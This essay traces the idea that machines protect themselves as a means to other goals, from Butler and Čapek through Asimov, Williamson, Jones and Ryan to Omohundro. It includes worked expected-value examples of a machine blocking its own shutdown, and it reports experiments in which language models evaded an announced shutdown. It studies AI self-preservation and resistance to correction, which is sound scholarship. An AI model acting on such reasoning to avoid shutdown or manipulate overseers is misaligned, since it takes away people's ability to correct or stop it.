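# Machine self-preservation as a means to other goals: what was said before 2008

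## How a machine could come to protect itself without being told to

A machine may act to keep itself running even though nobody gave it any wish to survive. If it can do its task only while it is switched on, it has a reason to stay switched on. This idea is now a standard part of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could be hard to control, and the usual reference is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. He argued that the tendency comes from pursuing goals at all, including goals that look harmless.

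Machines that resist their makers appeared long before 2008 in novels and films, in the writing of the founders of computer science, and in the early publications of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation set up in 2000 to work on machines more intelligent than people. Whether any of these writers had Omohundro's idea depends on why their machines protect themselves. The reason is easy to mistake, because a machine that protects itself looks much the same from outside whatever its reason.

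An agent is anything that chooses its actions by what they are likely to bring about, whether or not it has feelings. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something an agent pursues only because it expects that doing so will serve another goal. For someone taking a train to visit a friend, catching the train is a subgoal, and if the friend cancels, they no longer have that reason to catch it.

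Built-in self-protection comes from a designer or from selection, and a machine has it whatever its other goals. An engineer who programs a robot vacuum cleaner to return to its charger when the battery runs low has built in a simple form of it. Selection can produce it without an engineer. If machines copy themselves and the cautious ones last longer, later generations will be cautious. A fictional robot that dreads death as an animal does also has built-in self-protection, provided the dread has nothing to do with what the robot is trying to do.

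Derived self-protection is a subgoal that a machine adopts because it predicts that being stopped would defeat another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted this with valuing survival for its own sake, which he said people seem to do. He wrote that a designer could leave that value out of a machine entirely, but that under a fairly wide range of conditions the machine would still care about surviving as a means to its other goals.

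### The shutdown argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning that produces derived self-protection is short.

1. The agent has a goal.
2. It predicts what will follow if someone stops it.
3. On that prediction, the goal would be worse served than if the agent kept running.
4. The agent can do something that makes the stop less likely.
5. So it has a reason to do it.

Omohundro later summarized this argument in one sentence about chess, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a player's goal is to play good chess, and it will play none once turned off, it should try not to be turned off. He added that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. His lecture slides, which CAIML, a research centre at TU Wien, keeps online, include the line "I can't fetch the coffee if I'm dead". In an essay for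 OpenMind, an online publication of the bank BBVA, Russell says the tendency has nothing to do with a survival instinct or any other biological notion.

The argument needs every one of its steps. Bostrom's version starts from a goal that extends into the future, so it does not apply to a machine that has finished its work and has no further goals. A chess program with no representation of its own power supply cannot make the prediction in step 2. If it had that knowledge but could output only legal chess moves, it would probably fail at step 4. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a preference for continuing does not establish that a system will resist interruption, since the system also needs available actions that affect the interruption. Step 3 is false for some goals, such as Omohundro's example of turning oneself off, which he calls "perverse" and thinks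 irrelevant to most real systems.

Step 5 is also weaker than it may sound, because it gives the agent only a reason to survive, which other reasons may outweigh. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this against the modern form of the argument, arguing that an agent may have many final goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that survival may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set.

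### A worked example

Suppose a machine has one task, and finishing it is worth 100 on the scale the machine uses to compare outcomes. If it keeps running, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing. There is a 0.3 chance that someone switches it off first. The machine can prevent this, say by locking the door to the room with the switch, but doing so subtracts 2 on the same scale. It chooses the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability.

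If it does nothing, it has a 0.7 chance of being left on and then a 0.9 chance of finishing:

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63

If it locks the door, it certainly stays on, and pays for the lock:

0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88

So the machine locks the door. The 25-point difference comes entirely from the task, because survival is assigned no value of its own.

The result doesn't depend on the danger being large. With these figures, the lock is worthwhile whenever the chance of a switch-off is above about 2.2 percent. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes an exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which Russell goes further. He describes a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He says the robot will press the button however small the risk of being switched off. That is correct if pressing the button has no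 drawback for the robot, but if protecting itself would reduce the robot's reward, some risks are too small to justify it.

Now put a second machine next to the first. It is just as willing to do the task, it takes over if someone switches the first one off, and it then finishes with probability 0.855, so it is slightly worse at the job. Doing nothing is now worth the old 63 plus whatever the successor can be expected to achieve:

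63 + 0.3 × 0.855 × 100 = 88.65

Locking the door is still worth 88, but the machine now leaves it unlocked. Its goal and its way of reasoning haven't changed, but keeping this particular machine on now adds too little to the goal to justify the lock. Staying on gains 1.35 points, because the first machine is a little better at the job than its successor, while locking the door loses 2. If the successor were equally good, staying on would gain nothing, and if it were better, the first machine would have a reason to get itself switched off. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists this as an exception, saying that the less capable of two AIs with the same goal may decide to destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger one.

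Then add some built-in self-protection. Say the designer has included a penalty of 20 that applies whenever someone switches the machine off, no matter what becomes of the task. The chance of that is 0.3, so the penalty takes 6 off the value of doing nothing:

88.65 − 0.3 × 20 = 82.65

This is less than 88, and the machine locks the door again, although the task would be in good hands without it.

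All three cases fit one formula. Write *V* for the value of the task, *q* for the chance of a switch-off, *p* and *s* for the chances that the machine and its successor finish, *d* for the built-in penalty and *c* for the cost of prevention. The machine resists when

*q* × [*V* × (*p* − *s*) + *d*] > *c*

The term containing *V* is the derived motive. It shrinks as the successor improves and is zero when nothing is left to do. The built-in motive, *d*, stays the same in either case.

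The two kinds of self-protection lead to different behaviour only when the goal no longer depends on the machine, either because another can take over or because the work is finished. While the work is unfinished and there is no successor, both machines lock the door, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. The machine with the penalty expects 88 if it locks the door and 57 if it doesn't, while the machine without the penalty expects 88 and 63. Once the work is done, the machine without the penalty has nothing to protect, so it won't give up 2 to lock the door. The machine with the penalty still expects to lose 6 if it does nothing, so it locks the door.

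The machine has to trust its successor a great deal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, grants that losing one copy matters less when many copies are running. But he thinks each copy will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The example strongly supports him, since the machine must be about 97.5 percent sure that the successor will really pursue the task before it leaves the door unlocked. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that for software that can copy itself exactly or move between bodies, keeping one particular body going need not matter much, and that such an agent has most reason to preserve its goal.

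Some recent evidence resembles the successor case, though it is weak. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A team at Google DeepMind then found that the three leading models it tested stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. We would expect this if their motive for avoiding shutdown were purely derived. But the team got the same result just by explaining to the models how to shut themselves down, so the promise of a replacement may have had little to do with it.

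A designer can also build in a value that counteracts self-preservation. In an article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro suggests placing a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances. Choosing how high is harder than one might expect. In the case without a successor, the machine stops locking the door only if accepting a switch-off is worth more than about 83 to it. If it is worth more than 90, the machine does better switched off than running, and has a reason to press the switch itself. Thorstad reports a similar result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better shut down will reliably bring about the shutdown.

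### Four questions for the earlier texts

We can ask four questions of any author before 2008, even though these authors did not give probabilities and a novelist need not explain a robot's motives at all. The example makes these questions fairly precise.

1. Does the text name a goal other than survival?
2. Does the machine's self-protection follow from that goal?
3. Would it lapse if the goal no longer needed the machine?
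4. Does the author claim this of one machine, or of nearly all?

If a machine in a text has no other goal, its self-protection can only be built in, since there is nothing to derive it from. Fictional robots tend to have jobs, but a job alone does not make their self-protection derived. A robot may have a mission and also be afraid to die, without the text connecting the two. Self-protection counts as derived only if the text says or clearly shows that the machine protects itself *because* stopping would spoil the task.

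The question about lapsing is the strictest, and most authors had no occasion to consider it. If a story includes a replacement for the machine or a finished task, the machine's response is good evidence of which motive it has. If the story includes neither, the omission isn't evidence either way, and the reader has to judge from the wording, which is sometimes inconclusive.

The last question is how general the claim is. A story about one computer with one mission can contain the whole shutdown argument and still imply nothing about other machines. Omohundro's claim was general. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his 2008 conference talk on his paper, he spoke of "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and said that he did not care what the goal was or what kind of program pursued it. Survival is then a convergent subgoal, meaning that it serves so many different final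 goals that very different agents can be expected to adopt it. A general claim can still differ from his. For example, an author might hold that every machine that evolves by selection will defend itself, but be describing only built-in self-protection.

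## Self-protection bred into machines or built in by their makers

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler proposed that machines are a new kingdom of life. He wrote that they are developing far faster than plants and animals did, and that they will one day rule the people who make them. Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, made this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

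Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People decide which varieties last by buying one engine and scrapping another, and manufacturers copy the kind that sells. People select for usefulness, and a machine that keeps breaking down isn't very useful, so some self-protection can build up over the generations without any machine having a reason for it.

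Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the preface to the revised edition, he recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed much of their machinery after reading a scholar's treatise against it. He translates the treatise in three chapters, starting with *The Book of the Machines*. In the last of these, the scholar says that the steam engine supplies itself with oil, shows its attendants what it needs, and regulates its power with a governor. He argues that people keep improvements that guard against emergencies, and that these will add up over a hundred thousand years.

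In 1863 Butler thought that no individual machine wants to survive. He gave the machines of the future perpetually calm minds, with no wants and no ambition. The scholar in *Erewhon* is less definite. He compares machines with a plant that closes its petals on a fly, and with a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. He argues that a thing can pursue its own interest very effectively without anything we would recognise as thought, but he doesn't settle whether we should call this wanting. His line "they fear death as much as we do" is easy to misquote because it appears in the middle of a passage about steam engines, but "they" refers to the lower animals.

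Butler also writes that machines bear no malice towards people who destroy a whole race of them, provided that those people make a better one instead. This resembles the worked example, in which the machine leaves the door unlocked because a good successor is waiting, but Butler's machines don't compare themselves with their successors. People stop building the old design and build the better one, which doesn't require any engine's agreement.

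In both Butler's letter and the scholar's argument, the machines are hard to switch off because people depend on them so much. The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine, and Butler adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The scholar reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their machines and all knowledge of how to make more, so he asks only for the destruction of the last three hundred years' inventions.

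Selection for usefulness would probably even work against a machine that fought its operator, since few people would buy an engine that jammed its own stop valve. This would not apply to machines that copied themselves without human help, but Butler thought humans would control machine reproduction for a very long time. His machines therefore resemble farm animals, whose breeders decide which ones multiply, more than the wild animals whose selfishness Eliezer Yudkowsky later traced to evolution.

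Butler's answers to the four questions are mostly negative. He gives the machines no goal that could lead them to protect themselves, and they don't resist replacement by something better. But like Omohundro, he makes his claim about machines in general.

### Pain for industrial reasons

A manufacturer can build self-protection into a machine directly, which is faster than breeding it. The Czech writer Karel Čapek has a scientist do this in the play that introduced the word "robot". The play opened in Prague in 1921. Its robots are artificial people made of synthetic flesh, which a factory mixes in vats. Their designer, young Rossum, started from the human being and left out whatever did not contribute to work.

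The English stage version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) shows early on how little the robots care about themselves. Domin, the general manager, wants to convince a visitor, Helena Glory, that his typist Sulla is a robot, so he orders another robot to take Sulla away and have her cut open. When Helena asks, Sulla says she would let this happen. She cannot tell whether she is afraid of death, but she knows that she would cease to move.

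The scene contains much of the shutdown argument. Sulla has work to do and correctly predicts that she will stop, yet she doesn't resist. Perhaps she has no goal that her typing serves. Hallemeier, who oversees the robots' training, says they have no will of their own. A robot that cared only about getting the letters typed might be just as calm, because the company has 347,000 more robots in its warehouse, and one could presumably take over. But Čapek gives no hint that Sulla is thinking of a replacement.

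This indifference costs the factory money. Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, says that a robot will put his hand into a machine, break a finger or smash his head, because it's all the same to him. Gall is therefore making pain nerves. When Helena asks why he wants the robots to suffer, he answers, "For industrial reasons", and calls pain "an automatic protection against damage". When she asks whether it will make them happier, he says it will make them less happy but technically more perfect.

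The robot's self-protection serves only the factory's purpose. The factory sells robots at 150 dollars each, the best of them last about twenty years, and a robot with a smashed head is a loss to his owner. A robot with Gall's nerves pulls his hand out of the machine because it hurts, without needing to know his price or care how much cloth the mill produces that day.

A maker's reason for giving a machine self-protection can thus differ from the machine's reason for protecting itself. Someone may choose a nervous dog to guard a warehouse because nervous dogs bark at burglars, but the dog barks because it is nervous, not to protect the warehouse. Similarly, a maker can install self-protection as a means to the maker's own ends while the machine holds it as an end. "End" may be too strong a word for pulling back a hand, but the robot doesn't do it for the sake of anything else.

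We can tell the two cases apart by imagining a change in the maker's circumstances. If robots became cheap enough that nobody minded losing one, Gall would have no reason to fit pain nerves, but the robots that already had them would still flinch. Suppose Gall had instead built a robot with the goal of saving the company money and given it its own price. This robot would also keep its hand out of the machinery, but its self-protection would be derived from that goal and would end when the company wrote the robot off.

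In the ten years between the first and second acts, Gall secretly makes some of the robots more human. One of these, Radius, smashes the statues in Helena's house and refuses to work. He tells her to send him to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective robots. Gall then examines Radius and sticks a needle into his hand, and Radius gives a violent start. Gall tells him that the mill will kill him and grind him to powder, and that the pain will make him scream. Radius trembles, then relaxes when Gall takes back the threat.

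Radius says plainly that he wants to be master over people. He could not achieve this if he were destroyed in the stamping mill, so he has a reason to protect himself as a means to that goal, but he never makes the connection. He asks more than once to be sent to the mill, and he starts trembling when Gall describes a painful death. Gall takes the trembling for fear and decides that Radius is hardly a robot any longer. As far as the scene shows, Radius's self-protection is built in, and a promise that another robot would carry on the struggle would not calm him. Čapek doesn't give this trait to robots in general, since Sulla lacks it.

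Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists both Butler's letter and *R.U.R.* as warnings that machines could threaten humanity. He seems right not to credit either with the idea of self-preservation as a subgoal. His earliest example of that idea is a 1977 novel.

### The Third Law and a robot going in circles

Isaac Asimov made self-protection a standard fitting. According to Roger Clarke, an Australian writer on information technology, Asimov worked out his Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell, and had them built into the "positronic" brains of all his fictional robots. There are three:

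1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

They first appeared in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), a story about a robot whose Third Law is too strong. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to reopen a mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The cells that shield the station from the heat are failing, and the engineers need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it hasn't returned. Donovan tracks it by radio and finds it circling the pool.

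Powell works out why. Each law sets up what he calls a potential in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential wins. When a robot walks into danger, the Third Law pushes it back, but an order to go on normally pushes it forward more strongly. Speedy is a new model and "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. Donovan also gave the order casually, which left the forward push weak. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, and the danger increases as Speedy gets closer. Speedy stays at the distance where the two pushes are equal.

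In an example with invented numbers, the danger is 10 at the pool and falls by 1 with every hundred yards, and Donovan's casual order pushes the robot forward with a strength of 6. In an ordinary robot, the Third Law pushes back with half the danger, which is never more than 5, so the robot reaches the pool and collects the selenium. In Speedy, it pushes back with twice the danger, which is 20 at the pool and 6 at 700 yards out, where the danger is 3. Speedy retreats if it is closer than 700 yards and advances if it is further away. The forces balance at every point 700 yards from the pool, so Speedy can move around that circle but can't leave it. An order stronger than 20 would have sent it all the way to the pool.

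The engineers can't get close enough to Speedy to give a new order that would take effect, so they try to strengthen the effect of the Third Law instead. They have the station's old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, and the acid gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy moves away from the pool, then drifts back as the gas disperses. In the example, an extra 2 units of danger everywhere would push the circle out to 900 yards for as long as the gas lasted. Powell realizes that they have only been moving the point of balance. He walks out into the sun, where his suit can protect him for about twenty minutes, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

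As the Laws are worded, a robot should obey even a casual order that puts it in danger, because the Second Law (obedience) ranks above the Third (self-protection). In the story, however, the Second Law prevails only because orders usually have a stronger effect on the robot than danger does, and a manufacturer can change that by strengthening the Third Law.

The Third Law belongs in *d* in the formula from the locked-door example, the penalty a designer adds for being stopped, regardless of what happens to the task. The manufacturer raised it to protect a valuable piece of property, but Powell's explanation doesn't require Speedy to know its own price. The station's old robots call everyone "Master" and won't normally move without a human rider. Powell puts this down to their makers, who were fighting a threatened ban on robots and wanted their product to seem safe, but there is no sign that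 the robots ever heard of the ban.

Speedy's behaviour is evidence that its caution isn't derived from the errand. A robot whose only goal was to deliver selenium would weigh its chance of getting some against its chance of being ruined on the way. It might go in quickly, try one of the other two pools a colleague had located, or return and report the problem. Speedy instead circles the pool, which brings in no selenium and is also poor self-preservation, because the gas corrodes it the whole time and it has begun to limp by the engineers' second trip. We would expect this behaviour from two separate drives with no common goal for choosing between them.

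Speedy has goals besides survival, or at least rules that work like goals, but its self-protection follows from none of them. Asimov doesn't show what Speedy would do if another robot could take over the errand. But Powell describes the push of the Third Law as automatic and ties it to danger alone, which suggests that a replacement would make no difference. The law applies to every robot in the story because manufacturers build it in, so its reach implies nothing about a machine built without it.

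### Does ranking last make the Third Law a means?

The Third Law could still be called instrumental. A robot must give up its existence when an order or a human life requires it, so its survival appears to serve obedience and human safety.

But a ranking only settles which rule the robot follows when two conflict. It doesn't explain why the robot has a rule to protect itself. A father who would die to save his daughter may still value his own life for itself, and he would avoid danger even if he had no daughter.

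The same test works on robots. Without the First and Second Laws, Asimov's robot would still protect its existence, now without any exceptions. If self-protection were a subgoal of those two laws, it would have disappeared with them. If only the Third Law is removed, a robot that plans how to carry out its orders will still avoid a furnace on its way to the selenium, because it can't deliver the selenium if it melts, so the Third Law is largely unnecessary for a machine that reasons as Omohundro describes.

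The Third Law would still affect an idle robot, as the built-in penalty affected the machine that had finished its task. If the robot had no orders left, no people were nearby, and it didn't expect anyone to need it again, only the Third Law would make it step out of the way of a falling rock.

The First Law is a more promising source of a derived motive for self-protection. If a robot must not let people come to harm through inaction, it has a reason to stay in working order, since a wrecked robot can't rescue anyone. No character in "Runaround" draws this inference, but Asimov did so eight years later in "The Evitable Conflict", where the machines that run the world's economy protect themselves for humanity's sake.

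## Fictional machines that protect themselves for the sake of a task

Asimov (1950) closes *I, Robot*, his collection of robot stories, with "The Evitable Conflict". Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy, one for each region. Like all robots, they must obey the Laws of Robotics. Engineers used each machine to design a more complicated one, ten times over, so no human can check their work in detail any more. War, famine and unemployment have disappeared. Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at the mercury mines of Almaden in Spain.

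Stephen Byerley, the official who co-ordinates the four regions, suspects sabotage. In each case, someone involved belongs to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who hate taking instructions from a computer. Byerley thinks they are trying to discredit the Machines by deliberately ignoring their answers, and he wants to outlaw the Society. When he consults Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, she tells him that the Machines are causing the trouble themselves to get rid of the people who threaten them.

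She reasons as follows:

1. The Machines work for all humanity, so for them the First Law means that they may not harm humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing.
2. Economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else does.
3. The likeliest cause of future dislocation is the destruction of the Machines.
4. So the Machines must look after themselves first.

Calvin says, "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." This is derived self-protection, and the reasoning includes every step of the shutdown argument. The Machines have a goal, they predict that it would be harder to achieve without them, and their control of the economy lets them act to prevent this. They don't act out of fear, since Calvin says earlier in the story that they have no personality.

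### Losing a factory

The Machines act so gently that their victims barely notice. Rama Vrasayana runs a plant that extracts iodine from brine. The Machine lets a competitor with a better process open in the same city and fails to warn Vrasayana to modernise or merge. His plant goes out of business, and he takes a job at the new plant with less responsibility and probably less pay. At the canal, part of the excavation caves in. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, insists that he followed the Machine's answer, but officials get a different answer when they rerun his figures. They offer him a lower post and he resigns. The company that mines Almaden is selling out to local owners, and Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose their positions too, if they haven't already.

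Calvin says that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. The same goal that gives the Machines a reason to protect themselves also limits how they do it, because harm to people counts as a cost. We can see this by putting invented numbers into the formula from the locked-door example. Let 1 be the harm a man suffers when he loses a good position, let a death count as 1,000, and let a well-run world economy be worth 1,000,000. With the Machines, the economy runs well with probability 0.99, and without them with probability 0.90. The Society has one chance in 10,000 of getting the Machines destroyed. Removing that danger is worth

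0.0001 × 1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.90) = 9

So a Machine would demote up to eight men to remove the danger, but it wouldn't kill even one of them. If people could run the economy just as well by themselves, it wouldn't demote anybody.

If the Society's chance of success rose to one in fifty, removing the danger would be worth 1,800, and the benefit of a killing would outweigh its harm. Calvin's four steps contain no fixed limit, though her word "minimally" sounds like one. On those steps alone, the Machines are gentle because the Society is weak. Villafranca's case is already more troubling than she makes it sound. If he is telling the truth, the Machine let him dig a cutting that would not stand up to heavy rain. The administrator who tells Byerley about the cave-in doesn't remember any deaths, but the Machine risked the workers' lives.

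The Machines are also subject to the Third Law, the built-in rule of self-protection, but that law can't explain what happens to Vrasayana. It ranks below the First Law, so by itself it would never permit a robot to make a man lose his factory. Self-protection that a robot derives from the First Law has the First Law's rank, so in Calvin's argument survival moves from last place to first, although no one has changed the laws.

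On Calvin's reasoning, the Machines would have no further reason to preserve themselves if humanity stopped needing them, though Asimov doesn't take the argument that far. Calvin wonders whether people might be happier in a farming or herding society, with less culture and a smaller population, and says that the Machines would then have to lead them there. Such a society might have no use for computers that run a world economy. Lincoln Ngoma, who administers the tropics, doubts the third step of her argument. He calls the Machine a labour-saving device and says that his region could manage without it, though more slowly and less well.

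Calvin admits that she is guessing. When Byerley's staff asked the Machine about the steel error, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this to mean that the Machine has an explanation that would hurt people to hear, but almost any refusal to answer would fit her theory. Even if she is wrong about the Machines, Asimov had published the whole inference by 1950, 27 years before the novel that Muehlhauser credits with it. Muehlhauser's timeline lists "The Evitable Conflict" only as further reading on how hard it is to put human values into a machine.

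### The humanoids and their Prime Directive

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, three years before *I, Robot*, and is a grimmer story about machines that look after people. Its humanoids are small black robots with a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on the planet Wing IV, the Central, controls them all. When they reach the small town of Two Rivers, they take over its banks, its police work and its kitchens. They confiscate knives, needles, footballs and any novel in which unhappy people get into danger.

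Underhill, a local salesman of old-fashioned androids, learns that his wife's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. Sledge is building a weapon in the garage apartment to destroy the Central, which is 109 light-years away. He tells Underhill why the humanoids guard themselves. He thought the worst fault of earlier robots was that people could tamper with them, so he designed the new system to resist interference. "It was built to protect the Directive from human meddling," he says, and adds that it did so even against him.

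The humanoids' self-protection starts as a design feature, like the pain nerves in *R.U.R.*, but Sledge wanted to protect his robots' purpose rather than their bodies.

The humanoids then go well beyond what Sledge designed. A man who blames Sledge for them gets past their search beams and automatic weapons and shoots at Sledge. They conclude that their defences are too weak and prepare to move the planet's population to other worlds. Sledge, who by now regrets making them, goes to the tower to change the Directive. He had ordered that no humanoid may touch him or limit his freedom unless he asks, but they ignore the order and put him on a ship. They learn about an unfamiliar kind of screen from the gunman's equipment, and by the time Sledge fires his weapon, they have shielded the Central against it.

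Nobody had told them to do these things, but Sledge had already decided that they would protect the Directive. They worked out only how to do it. In the same way, a night watchman may decide for himself to mend the fence and buy a dog, but he still guards the yard because someone hired him to.

The humanoids seem to have a separate rule for protecting the Directive, although a machine that cared only about preventing harm would protect it too. If Sledge weakened the Directive, people would go back to smoking, boxing and driving their own cars, and by the humanoids' standards many would come to harm. The evidence for a separate rule is what happens after Sledge's weapon fails. He collapses, and the humanoid in the room doesn't help him, explaining that the danger to the Directive has passed and so it can once more neither aid nor hinder him. If concern for people could override his immunity,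 it should have done so when he lay dying on the floor. The immunity gives way only when the Directive itself is under threat, which is what we would expect if Sledge had built in the Directive's protection as he describes.

The humanoids do reason openly from the Directive about energy. They knew about Sledge's weapon from the start and let him finish it because the same process can drive power stations. Their present plants run on heavy metals, which are in limited supply, and the humanoid says that full service under the Directive will eventually require the new source. "Now we can serve men forever," it tells him. Williamson's 1947 story therefore has a clear case of machines seeking a resource purely for the sake of their task, in the same scene as self-protection that is largely built in. Muehlhauser lists the story for the unintended results of the humanoids' rules, but doesn't mention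 the resource-seeking or the self-protection.

One unit tells Underhill that humanoids can't injure a human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another", which is close to Calvin's rule for the Machines. Yet the humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, erase his memory of creating them, and tell Underhill that they removed a tumour. Since Sledge is cheerful afterwards, they count the operation as a service. A goal that penalises harm to people restrains a machine only as far as the machine recognises the harm.

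### Colossus and the threat of war

In the British author D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the protection a machine gets from its builders is easier to distinguish from the protection it arranges for itself. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F*, Charles Forbin has helped create a master computer to co-ordinate all the defences of the western world, and the Soviets have been building a similar one, Guardian.

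According to Kirkus Reviews, the builders set Colossus up so intricately that nobody can touch it once it has started, let alone turn it off. This protection requires no motive in the computer. The builders presumably thought that Colossus would not work as a deterrent if a spy or a nervous official could switch it off. In terms of the formula, they reduced the chance of a switch-off towards zero, which leaves the machine very little reason to defend itself.

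According to the publisher's description of Colossus on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, the machines Colossus and Guardian begin to communicate, escape the limits their creators set, and subjugate those creators by threatening nuclear war. Forbin and the President, who has given Colossus control of the missiles, then have to find a way to shut it down.

It is easy to derive Colossus's self-protection from a goal of preventing war. In a fuller version of the same description on Worlds Without End, a science fiction site, the President announces when he hands over the missiles that he has ensured peace. If Colossus has that goal, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because they would get their missiles back and could start a war. It can do this by threatening them, and if they give in, it doesn't have to carry out the threat. Threatening a war to prevent one is not contradictory,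 and the governments that built the two computers had been doing it for years.

The publisher's description also says that the designers left Colossus unable to understand emotion so that it would decide faster and more logically. That makes fear an unlikely motive, but none of these accounts of the novel gives Colossus's own reason for the threats. The builders may have instructed it to defend itself as part of the West's defences. The threats would then be an ingenious way of carrying out a built-in rule, like the humanoids' shield. *Colossus* is therefore a plausible case of derived self-protection, but a weaker one than "The Evitable Conflict", where Calvin states the inference.

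Jones also wrote sequels. According to a summary of the trilogy by the reference publisher EBSCO, people eventually strip Colossus of its memory, using instructions from Mars. They then learn that Colossus had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it, and that the Martians are already on their way to a defenceless Earth. Stopping the machine defeated the purpose of defending people, as step 3 of the shutdown argument requires. That would have been a good reason for Colossus to protect itself, but the story doesn't prove that it was the actual reason.

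Muehlhauser again leaves self-preservation out of his entry. He credits the novel with the idea that an arms race between superpowers could lead to a machine takeover.

### Did P-1 work out that it should survive?

Muehlhauser does credit one novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he writes that its program "develops convergent instrumental subgoals" for self-preservation and resource acquisition, and he refers readers to Bostrom's 2012 paper for the concept.

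In *The Adolescence of P-1*, Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes the program. Kirkus Reviews describes it as a program to take over one computer system and infiltrate every system linked to it without detection. It absorbs 114 systems on its first day and survives Burgess's desperate attempts to destroy it. Three years later it contacts him. By then it converses in fluent English and controls about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States.

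P-1 has a theory of how it came to think. It tells Burgess that looking for more resources and avoiding detection were similar enough to hunger and fear to start an intelligence, once it had enough storage.

Burgess wrote P-1 to take over more systems, which led it to acquire resources, and to stay hidden, which led it to protect itself. These two instructions correspond closely to the two subgoals that Muehlhauser names. They worked like hunger and fear, although Burgess didn't give P-1 the feelings themselves. P-1 had both instructions before it could reason about anything, so it is hard to see how it could have developed them as means to some other goal. Burgess had his own reason for the secrecy, which the program didn't share. Kirkus says that he tried to scuttle the program before anyone noticed his hand in it.

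Muehlhauser's view has some support. Hiding is not the same as surviving, and to connect the two P-1 has to understand that people delete the intruders they find. P-1 also gives up hiding when that suits it. It contacts Burgess, the man who had tried to destroy it, because it needs a human agent, and it has him work on recruiting a scientist who can offer it permanent security through cryogenic storage. A program that could only follow its instruction to avoid detection would never have contacted him. By this point, concealment looks like a subgoal that P-1 will drop for something better.

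But that something better is P-1's own safety. Safety is also the purpose of the fake death that Muehlhauser mentions and of the violence in The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011), which describes P-1 as ready to do whatever it takes to protect itself. For Muehlhauser's claim to hold, P-1 would instead have to survive in order to do something else.

P-1 may also protect itself for the sake of a goal. Both reviews mention its ambitions, and its original instruction to infiltrate could serve as a goal, since a deleted program can't infiltrate anything. If Ryan had P-1 say that it must last because it has more systems to take over, Muehlhauser would be right about self-preservation, at least for this one program. But the comparison with hunger and fear suggests a more basic drive. A rabbit runs from a fox without reasoning that death would keep it from its goals, and P-1 seems to have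 started with drives of that kind and become extremely clever at serving them. The word "convergent" is too strong in either case, because the novel is about only one program.

### Guardians and other machines

When a machine's self-protection in these stories follows from its task, or plausibly could, that task is to look after people. The Machines keep humanity from harm, the humanoids guard men, and Colossus defends half the world. These jobs are never finished, and a good guardian should protect itself, because losing it would put people in danger. A reader could reasonably conclude that the mistake was to put a machine in charge of everyone's safety, and that a machine with a more modest job would let people switch it off.

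Calvin's argument even encourages this conclusion, since she says the economy depends on the Machines, so losing them would be a disaster. None of these authors applies the argument to a machine with an unimportant job, such as Omohundro's chess player. Nobody's welfare depends on its games, so Calvin's premise about economic harm would not apply, and no concern for people would keep its methods gentle.

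## HAL 9000: the mission, the secret and the fear of disconnection

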